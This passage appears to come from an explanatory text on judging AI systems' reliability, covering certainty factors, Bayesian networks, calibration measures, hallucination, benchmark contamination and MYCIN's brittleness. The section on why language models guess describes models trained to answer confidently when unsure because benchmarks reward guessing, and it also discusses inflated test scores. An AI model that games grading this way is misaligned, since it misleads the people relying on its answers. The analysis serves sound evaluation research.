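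In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, David Heckerman, who worked on a later generation of medical programs, uses a burglar alarm to illustrate the problem. Two neighbours phone Mr. Holmes to tell him that his alarm is ringing. Their calls support "alarm" with certainty factors of .5 and .9, which combine to .95. The alarm supports "burglary" at .99, so the calls support "burglary" at .94. This figure measures a change in belief, not the probability of a burglary. By Heckerman's conversion, a positive factor *CF* multiplies the odds by 1 / (1 − *CF*), which is about 17 here. If the chance of a burglary was one in 10,000 before the calls, it is about one in 600 after them.

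Then Holmes hears a radio report of an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He should now be more confident that the alarm rang and less confident that there was a burglary. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" can't produce this result, because it raises belief in a burglary whatever the reason for believing the alarm rang. A new rule that counts earthquakes as evidence against burglary would also be wrong, since it would apply even if nobody had phoned.

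Heckerman's other example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died at Chernobyl. If all three reports came from one source, they should count roughly as one, but the combining formula counts them as three.

### Bayesian networks and Pathfinder

A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, avoids these problems by recording which things directly influence which. In Holmes's case, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", from "alarm" to each neighbour's call, and from "earthquake" to the newscast. Each item has a table giving its probability for each combination of its direct causes, such as a 0.95 chance of the alarm ringing if there is a burglary and no earthquake. All other probabilities follow from these tables by the rules of probability. With Heckerman's figures, the chance of a burglary starts at 0.01 percent, rises to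 0.16 percent after the two calls, and falls to 0.06 percent after the newscast. Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors, later recommended these networks with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, showed that the approach could work on a large medical problem. It covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 features visible under a microscope. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports that the network contained 74,854 probabilities. The program could compute most of them from the others, which left 13,736 for the expert, Nathwani, to estimate. An earlier version had treated all features as independent of one another once the disease was known. Mapping the real dependencies took about 40 more hours and raised the number of diagnoses that matched Nathwani's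 own from 47 to 50 out of 53.

An experiment on an earlier version of Pathfinder suggests that the difference between a probability and a change in belief matters in practice. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman combined the same expert's probabilities in three ways for 24 cases. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, matched the expert's preferred diagnosis in 17 cases. A method closely related to certainty factors also matched it in 17, although the expert thought its probabilities reflected his beliefs less well. The third method treated the probability of a disease given each finding as if it were a certainty factor, combined these values with the formula *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), and matched the preferred diagnosis in only 12 cases.

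Another advantage of Pathfinder's probabilities was that they could be proved wrong by experience. Nathwani had stated that a certain cluster of cells never occurred in most of the diseases. While evaluating the program, he saw small numbers of these clusters where he did not expect them. He watched for them in his daily work over the next year and then supplied better figures.

A single counterexample can refute a probability of zero, but other probabilities need more evidence. Suppose a program gives a patient a 0.7 chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 0.3 chance of mononucleosis, and the patient has mononucleosis. As Heckerman and Nathwani point out, this doesn't make the program wrong, because 30 percent of such patients should have mononucleosis. To judge the 0.7, someone has to collect many cases in which the program gave that figure.

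### Calibration error and the Brier score

Weather forecasters have long been tested for calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. To measure how far an AI system is from being calibrated, evaluators group its answers by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

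The Brier score works on single answers. If *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the average of

(*c* − *y*)²

so lower is better. Suppose that the antibiotic adviser gives ten answers at 90 percent confidence and seven are right. The calibration error is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Each right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. An adviser who said "50 percent" every time would also score 0.25, so the overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of being right more often than not. If the adviser had said "70 percent" each time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score 0.21. Ten answers are too few to settle the matter, however. A perfectly calibrated adviser would get seven or fewer right about 7 percent of the time.

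Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. The two advisers from the first section are each right 80 percent of the time, but A fails on two types of patient out of ten, while B fails at random. If B says "80 percent" about every patient, it is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor learns nothing about which answers to check. If A says "100 percent" for the eight types it can handle and "0 percent" for the other two, it is also perfectly calibrated, and the doctor knows which answers to ignore. The Brier score reflects this difference, with 0.16 for B and zero for A. Evaluators use the term "discrimination" for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

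Neural networks made calibration a prominent concern. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the deep image classifiers of the time were more accurate than the smaller networks of the 1990s but overconfident, whereas the older networks had been fairly well calibrated. Their remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the same temperature setting that appears in the formula for token probabilities, using a separate set of labelled examples to choose its value. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so the network gives the same answers with more realistic confidence.

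### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

An LLM assigns a probability to every token it might write, and it can also write a sentence about how sure it is. These two measures of confidence may not match.

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on such questions. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after the initial training on text, but less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage naturally leads to calibration because it rewards the model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If the model's high probabilities were all somewhat too high, lowering them would improve its score. Rewarding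 good answers doesn't push the model toward calibration in the same way.

For longer answers, a token probability measures confidence in the wording as well as in the facts. A model might split its probability between "nitrofurantoin" and the brand name "Macrobid", and so appear unsure which drug to choose even though both names refer to the same one. Even a paragraph of sound advice has a tiny probability, because the model could have phrased it in many other ways.

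Evaluators can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that requests an integer from 0 to 100. The model produces this number in the same way as any other text, so "90" is not guaranteed to mean a 90% chance of being right. But evaluators can count how often the answers rated 90 are right without knowing how the model arrived at that number. Calibration is therefore easier to test than the faithfulness of written reasoning, if evaluators can tell which answers are correct.

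### Disagreement among sampled answers

Another way to estimate an LLM's confidence is to ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to false answers in 2024, measures how much the replies differ in meaning. A program draws, say, ten answers and uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

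−Σ *p* ln *p*

If all ten answers recommend nitrofurantoin, even in different words, the entropy is zero. If eight recommend nitrofurantoin and two recommend trimethoprim–sulfamethoxazole, it is 0.50, and if they split evenly, it is 0.69.

Semantic entropy can detect when a model is guessing, but not when it makes the same mistake every time, as two examples from Kalai and colleagues illustrate. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers, so the method would have flagged the problem. They also asked the model how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, it always answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. The entropy is at most 0.69, and it would have been zero if the model had answered 2 every time.

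### Conformal prediction

The methods so far estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee instead, by letting the system offer more than one answer. Suppose that a model gives each possible bacterium a probability, and a hospital wants a list that contains the right one at least 90 percent of the time. The hospital can proceed as follows:

1. Take 99 past patients whose bacterium the laboratory has identified, none of whom were in the training data.
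2. For each patient, record the probability that the model gave to the correct bacterium.
3. Sort these 99 figures from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.08.
4. For a new patient, list every bacterium to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.08.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new patient is like the others, the probability that the model gives to that patient's bacterium is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 recorded figures. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no lower than the 90th highest. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a bad model will produce long lists.

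The guarantee depends on the new patient and the past ones being exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. This stops being true if resistance spreads or the hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient. The guarantee also applies only to accuracy averaged over all patients, so the lists could be right for 95 percent of adults and 50 percent of children and still meet the target, if children were rare enough.

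An LLM that writes free text has no fixed list of answers to choose from. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues adapted the method in 2024 by having the model decline to answer when its sampled answers disagree too much. They set the cutoff using questions with known answers, to keep the rate of false answers below a chosen limit. The method still assumes exchangeability, which is harder to defend for a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything than for one hospital's laboratory.

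### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model, usually made with no sign of doubt. By June 2026, a public tracker had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier (cited in Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*).

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a two-part explanation. The first part concerns the initial training on text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has little to go on, and many other birthdays won't appear at all. Their theorem implies that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has had only this initial training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if all the training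 data was accurate.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. A model could learn to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might give partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about incentives.

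They propose that benchmarks state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure. Some school examinations have long penalised wrong answers for the same reason. An evaluator could repeat the questions with several targets and check whether the model withholds the right answers each time, without ever asking it for a number.

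OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show how those results score under different rules.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

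o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, though it makes nearly three times as many errors. Subtracting more than about 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking.

### Disputes about the explanation

Kalai and colleagues argue that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by connecting a database of answers to a calculator and having the system say "I don't know" to everything else. This disproves some researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable, but such a system would be of little use to a doctor with an unusual patient. The practical question is how many useful answers a model must withhold to avoid a given number of false ones.

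The theory also uses a narrower notion of truth than its conclusions might suggest. The birthday argument extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which *Innovation* (2026) examines. In that framework, a "fact" is whatever could appear in the kind of documents the model learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper divides statements into valid ones and errors, but it still has to assume that someone can tell the two apart.

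The claim about incentives is harder to assess. Guessing certainly raises scores under the usual grading, but this doesn't show how much of the problem the grading causes. OpenAI reduced the error rate on SimpleQA from 75 to 26 percent between the two models above, while the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Developers evidently have some freedom to train for caution regardless of how leaderboards score it.

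Penalties can also cause problems when developers use them in training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes one way such training can collapse and proposes a fix. In an extreme case, a model declines to answer every time, so all its attempts score zero and training has no better attempt to reinforce.

### Confidence and abstention in 2026

Recent models differ widely in how often they decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this with a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right (arrowtsx.dev, *Bigger models are not the way*, 2026). In June 2026 the rate was 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5, 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 percent for GLM-5.2.

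The rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer, so a rate of 94 percent therefore does not mean that 94 percent of the model's answers were false. By the same definition, gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 26 / (26 + 52), or 33 percent, and o4-mini's would be 99 percent. A doctor also needs the share of all answers that are wrong, which depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly.

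In November, Voss reported a rate of 4.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on version 1.1 of the benchmark, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. If version 1.1 calculates the rate the same way as the earlier version, Carbon abstained on nearly all the questions it could not answer correctly. This is strong evidence that a capable model can learn to abstain, at least on factual questions with short answers.

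Confidence is harder for agents to estimate, because they have to judge whether they have completed a task with many steps. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require web browsing and work with files, where it was worse in some of the newest models. If a hospital sent only such an agent's low-confidence answers to a doctor, it could miss many of the errors even though the agent's confidence matched its accuracy on average.

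## Scores on unseen test questions

To find out how often a system is right, evaluators need cases with known answers. MYCIN's builders had about a hundred by 1973, but they had used the same cases to correct the program's rules. Its success on those cases was therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on new patients.

### Libraries of old cases

Old cases are still useful for catching new mistakes. A rule added to fix one problem can interact with existing rules and worsen the advice for a patient the system used to handle well. *The Problem of Evaluation* therefore recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them all after each change. Software engineers call this regression testing, and it works for any kind of system. A hospital with an LLM adviser could rerun its old cases whenever the developer releases a new version, as long as it compares the recommended drugs rather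 than the wording.

A system can pass every case in its test library and still fail on new ones, because its builders keep changing it until it passes. In the extreme case, a program could have one rule for each of the library's hundred patients, such as "if this is patient 12, give penicillin". It would get all hundred cases right but have no rule for a new patient.

MYCIN's builders divided the development of an expert system into nine stages. The third included informal test cases, and many systems never got past it. The fourth was a formal test on randomly selected cases, which they warned might show that a promising system did not perform at an expert level. Their main examples of systems that had reached the fourth stage were MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration.

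A statistical model's weights are adjusted automatically to fit past cases, and a model with enough weights can memorise those cases. Image networks did this even when researchers shuffled the labels on their training images. Builders therefore keep some cases out of training and use them only to score the finished model. The test set for the Korean antibiotic model, for example, was a quarter of the data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the idea of a shared test back to at least 1959, when Bill Highleyman outlined many of its principles in a thesis on handwriting recognition. He also mailed his data to other researchers. Shared tests became the field's main evidence only after funders had stopped trusting the alternatives.

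### Why funders wanted scores

In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, published the ALPAC report on machine translation. Liberman recounts in *Fred Jelinek*, his obituary of the leader of IBM's speech group, that the report persuaded the US government to stop funding the field, although it had argued for basic research on language as an alternative. In 1969 Pierce also attacked speech recognition, in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate programs that did very little or failed in obscure ways, so nobody learned anything definite, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Most American companies and universities then left speech recognition or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words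 from one speaker.

Other parts of AI kept their funding for longer, with little better evidence. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, judged its AI projects in the 1980s. Its program managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and the researchers had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another in front of the managers. The managers therefore watched for nervous speakers and studied the faces of the other researchers in the room.

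By 1985, Jelinek's group at IBM was already comparing competing programs on fixed sets of training and test data, with a score that a computer calculated. That year Allen Sears of DARPA proposed turning this into a competition between research groups, and his colleague Charles Wayne organised the first one in 1987. Each team's program transcribed recordings that the team had never heard, and the score was the share of words it got right. When DARPA later extended the approach to machine translation, it hired NIST to prepare the secret test data and act as referee.

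The 1987 contest had two entrants: a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that estimates the most probable words behind a sequence of sounds. It won narrowly that year, and when five more teams joined the following year, it beat the rule-based approach decisively. Word accuracy was a crude measure, since missing "not" counted the same as missing "the". Even so, the scores clearly resolved a dispute that years of theoretical argument had not, and they helped move the field from hand-written rules to models fitted to data.

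### What the scores gained and what they left out

Liberman argues that the frequent tests had large benefits, although some researchers complained that they felt like being back in kindergarten. A newcomer could start work at once, with a defined task and the data to attempt it. Funders could see steady progress and keep paying for the research even when no product was ready. Over several decades, many small improvements added up to usable speech recognition and translation without any major breakthrough.

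The practice spread well beyond DARPA. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online as the UCI repository. Anyone could train a model on one part of a dataset, test it on the rest and compare its score with published scores.

Koch and Peterson think that judging methods by test scores has narrowed the field's idea of progress. Early machine-learning papers often plotted learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data stood out. Tables that report only accuracy have largely replaced them. Researchers who need a record score have good reason to start from the current best method and improve it slightly. In about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while work on rival methods stayed roughly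 level even though the field was growing rapidly.

These counts show that the field narrowed, but not how much of this was due to benchmarks. Neural networks had also just won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers would have switched to them anyway. There is more direct evidence that benchmarks neglected qualities other than correctness. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular collection of 76 benchmarks and found that 74 measured whether answers were correct. Of the other two, one measured fairness and the other robustness. None was dedicated to privacy, security, efficiency or interpretability.

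### What a score supports

Suppose the antibiotic adviser answers 1,000 held-out questions and gets 900 right. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 90 percent. To estimate its accuracy *p* on new questions, evaluators add a margin for the luck of the draw. With *n* questions, the usual 95 percent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.019, or about two percentage points, so the adviser's true accuracy is probably between 88 and 92 percent. The table shows the margin at 90 percent accuracy for different numbers of questions.

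| Questions | Example | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents | about 8 points |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions | about 4 points |
| 1,000 | The antibiotic adviser | about 2 points |
| 14,042 | MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects | about 0.5 points |

A comparison of two systems on the same questions depends on the questions that only one of them got right. If one system gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and another gets 910, the second may have been right on 30 questions that the first got wrong, and wrong on 20 that the first got right. Fifty tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about one time in five, so the lead of one percentage point could easily be luck.

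Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what must be true for such an estimate to hold:

- Nobody used the test cases to build the model.
- The test cases are independent draws from the same population as the future cases.
- There are enough of them.

The formula accounts only for the number of cases. If the test patients are all adults and half of the future patients are children, adding more adults to the test set will make the estimate more precise for adults but won't measure how well the system performs on children.

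Developers can also make test scores misleading without training on the test questions. Google explains that once a team changes its model because of an earlier score, the model depends on the test data. Scores can then keep rising while the model's real performance stays the same. Picking the highest-scoring of many models also inflates the reported score. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90 percent and make unrelated errors, the best of them will score about 92.4 percent on 1,000 questions by luck.

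### The ImageNet replication

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning models on the same public ImageNet photographs for years, which gave good reason to suspect that the scores were inflated. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected and labeled new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original 50,000 test images, where the margin of sampling error was only about 0.4 points.

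Recht's group concluded that scores dropped mainly because the new images were slightly harder. When they chose images on which more of the human labellers had agreed, most of the drop disappeared. If the main cause had been developers tuning their models to the old test images, the later models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost some of their lead. But the order of the models stayed almost the same, and an improvement on the old images usually meant a somewhat larger one on the new images. The group had tried to copy the original test set but had drawn from a different population, and this contributed more to the drop than years of reuse.

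In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes from results like these that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is deliberately different from ImageNet. When they retrained the main ImageNet models on it, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

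*Position* (2026) is more sceptical, citing evidence that the winning method often depends on the choice of test set and that random variation between training runs can exceed the reported gains. The two views are compatible if large differences carry over to other test sets and small ones often don't. A good ranking would help a hospital choose between two advisers, but it would not show how many patients the better one will fail.

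### Test questions in the training data

ImageNet's developers knew which images they had trained on, but LLM developers train on huge collections of internet text that may include the benchmark questions and their answers. Evaluators call this contamination, and outsiders usually can't check for it. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) gives the example of an agency buying drones that use an LLM to turn text messages into commands. The agency has no information about the model or its training data, and can only test the finished product.

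If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and would get a fraction *a* of the rest right, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

Suppose model A has seen none of the test questions and has a true accuracy of 70 percent, so it scores 70 percent. Model B has a true accuracy of 60 percent but has memorised 30 percent of the answers. It scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, or 72 percent, and ranks above the better model. Contamination can therefore make rankings unreliable, even though they held up well for ImageNet. Searching the training data for exact copies of the questions won't find every case, since a translation or an online discussion of a question may help the model just as much.

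One way to measure the effect of contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Evidently, contamination had inflated some scores but did not explain most of the ability that the benchmark measured.

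Hardt suggests a different remedy, in which evaluators train every model further on the same practice questions before testing it, so that a model that had already practised loses its advantage. The ranking is fairer, but the scores describe the retrained models rather than the ones people use. Evaluators also need enough access to each model to train it.

### One model, many populations

The Korean antibiotic model was built for one task at one hospital, so its developers could draw test cases from the population it was meant for. LLMs have no single population of uses to sample from. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that people use them for translation, summarization, classification, question answering and much else, so testers have to cover many tasks.

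The mix of cases in a test can greatly change a model's score. Suppose an LLM chooses the right antibiotic for 95 percent of tidy exam questions and 70 percent of real, incomplete patient notes. If exam questions make up 80 percent of a benchmark, its score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. In a hospital where 80 percent of the cases are incomplete notes, the same model is right 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75 percent of the time. A hospital that knows its own mix can recalculate the score, but only if the developer publishes separate results for each type of case.

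Hardt points out that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the leaders. This can happen when the benchmark ranks models by their average place across tasks. Suppose model A comes first and B second in diagnosis and in drug choice, while B comes first and A second in writing letters to patients. A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two models that come last in diagnosis and drug choice but write letters better than A and worse than B. A drops to fourth place for letters and its average becomes 2, while B's average stays at 1.67, so B leads even though neither A nor B has changed.

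### Wrong answer keys and perfect scores

Every score also depends on which answers the evaluators accept as correct. In the airline part of τ-bench, 24 of the 50 tasks had errors in the answer key. If all those errors made the grader reject correct work, a perfect agent would score 52 percent.

An unusually high score can be a warning sign when a benchmark's answer key contains errors. Suppose that 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong and a model scores 98 percent. At most 95 of those points can come from questions with correct answers in the key, so the model must have matched the key's wrong answers on at least 3 percent of the questions. It may have memorised the key, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

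Scattered labelling errors do less damage to rankings, because they tend to lower every model's score. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when the people labelling test cases are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect only one label per case and use the effort saved to label more cases. But someone who needs a model's actual failure rate, rather than its rank, has to find out how many labels are wrong.

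Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores approach 100 percent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best methods reach about 99.87 percent accuracy, or 13 errors in 10,000 test images. Such a benchmark is nearly useless for ranking good models. A near-perfect score would still be good news for a buyer if the test cases resembled the cases the system would handle in use and the answer key was correct.

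Showing that a system rarely makes errors requires a large test. If a system makes no errors on *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A perfect score on 1,000 cases therefore supports a claim of fewer than 3 errors per 1,000. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 cases without an error, and an answer key with an error rate at least that low. Few benchmarks are close to this large or this accurate.

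### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Most people who look up a benchmark score want to know about an ability, such as medical reasoning, rather than performance on one list of questions. Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence tests. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the intended ability.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well LLM benchmarks deal with it. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each. The main results were:

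- 78.2 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3 percent took their questions only from datasets that happened to be readily available, and another 27.0 percent did so in part.
- 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
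- 16.0 percent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between these percentages therefore mean little, but the lack of error estimates is too widespread for reviewer disagreement to explain it.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics contest, as an example of how convenient questions can mislead. Many researchers test LLMs on it. Because the contest forbids calculators, its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers. Medical exams have a similar weakness as a source of test cases for the antibiotic adviser. They usually state the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to find out which facts are relevant.

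Researchers can partly check construct validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the standard criteria. Models that score well on one test of mathematical reasoning should also score well on others (convergent validity), and scores on these tests should be more closely related to each other than to scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If scores on a medical reasoning test correlated as strongly with spelling scores as with scores on other medical tests, the test might be measuring general ability or the amount of training. These checks can expose a test that doesn't measure what its name suggests, but researchers have to compare scores with results in a hospital to show that a model with a high score will do well with patients.

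### Secret tests, fresh tests and error bars

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to keep the test questions secret, as NIST did for DARPA. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a similar program that NIST launched in July 2026. Developers submit their models for testing on data they have not seen. The program begins with models that analyse images in three fields, including quantum science. It is too early to tell whether its scores predict performance elsewhere any better than scores on public tests do.

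Test questions are also hard to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because evaluators have to send the questions there. A test may be truly unseen only the first time. Even a developer that never looks at the questions can tune its models to the scores. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes limiting such tuning by letting developers query the test data only through a program whose replies hardly depend on any single case, so they can't learn enough about particular cases to fit their models to them. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it can't help once the questions have entered the training data.

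Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. In "dynamic" benchmarks, people look for cases that the current model gets wrong, developers train on those cases, and the process repeats. This should keep the test hard, but Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems proved that progress can stall after a few rounds. Testing a model on questions chosen because it fails them also overstates its error rate. Writing new questions to the old specification, as Zhang's group did, avoids this bias, but the difficulty can easily shift, as it did in the ImageNet replication.

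Error bars are the easiest improvement to make. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST publication, distinguish a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider pool of questions they represent. To estimate the second, they use a statistical model that can be written in simplified form as

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

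where each LLM has an ability and each question a difficulty. They tried the approach on 22 LLMs and three benchmarks, and in many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. The difficulty estimates are useful too, because a question that the strongest models keep getting wrong may have a faulty answer. But the error bars are only as good as the statistical model's assumptions, and they don't cover contamination or a mismatch between the benchmark and the intended use.

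Official guidance on evaluation is recent and still incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance for running benchmarks on language models, was open for comment until March 31, 2026 and said consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the researchers who study agent reliability, replied that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, the steps where most of the problems above arise.

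A hospital could build its own test without waiting for better public benchmarks. It could draw 1,000 of its recent infections at random, have specialists check the accepted treatments, and run the adviser on the records as they stood when the doctor had to choose. These cases would come from the right population, and the developer is unlikely to have trained on them. If the adviser got 900 right, its accuracy on the hospital's infections would probably be within about two points of 90%, until the patients, the bacteria or the model changed. The main obstacle, as in MYCIN's evaluations, would be finding specialists with enough time to read the cases.

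## Tests with altered inputs

Testing an AI adviser on a hospital's old records measures how well it handles those cases as they were originally written. Another doctor may describe the same infection in other words or misspell the drug, and some patients will have illnesses that were not in the test. Evaluators therefore alter the inputs. They may change something that should not matter, such as spelling, and check that the answer stays the same. They may also make the inputs steadily harder or less familiar and see whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

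### Brittle expert systems

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle". He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually gave no warning when a case fell outside it.

John McCarthy gave the example of a doctor telling MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that, because cholera kills through severe diarrhoea and the loss of fluid. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not illness or death, so no rule could conclude that the fluid loss was more urgent than the infection.

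When MYCIN had no entry for a bacterium, it returned "unrecognized response", which showed that it could not handle the case. For example, it had no entry for the organism that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. Cholera was more dangerous because MYCIN accepted the input and gave an ordinary-looking answer. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe the same weakness in expert systems of MYCIN's type, whose written knowledge often didn't specify its limits.

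McCarthy thought a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea anyway. Some of the specialists he asked thought it would be fine to sell MYCIN to doctors if someone kept the program up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it gave no sign of its limits.

Small changes were much less of a problem. Rounding MYCIN's weights rarely changed the treatments it recommended, and doctors typed only single words or standard phrases. A rule could run on evidence with a certainty of .21 but not .2, but anyone could find such cutoffs by reading the rules.

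### Small changes to images

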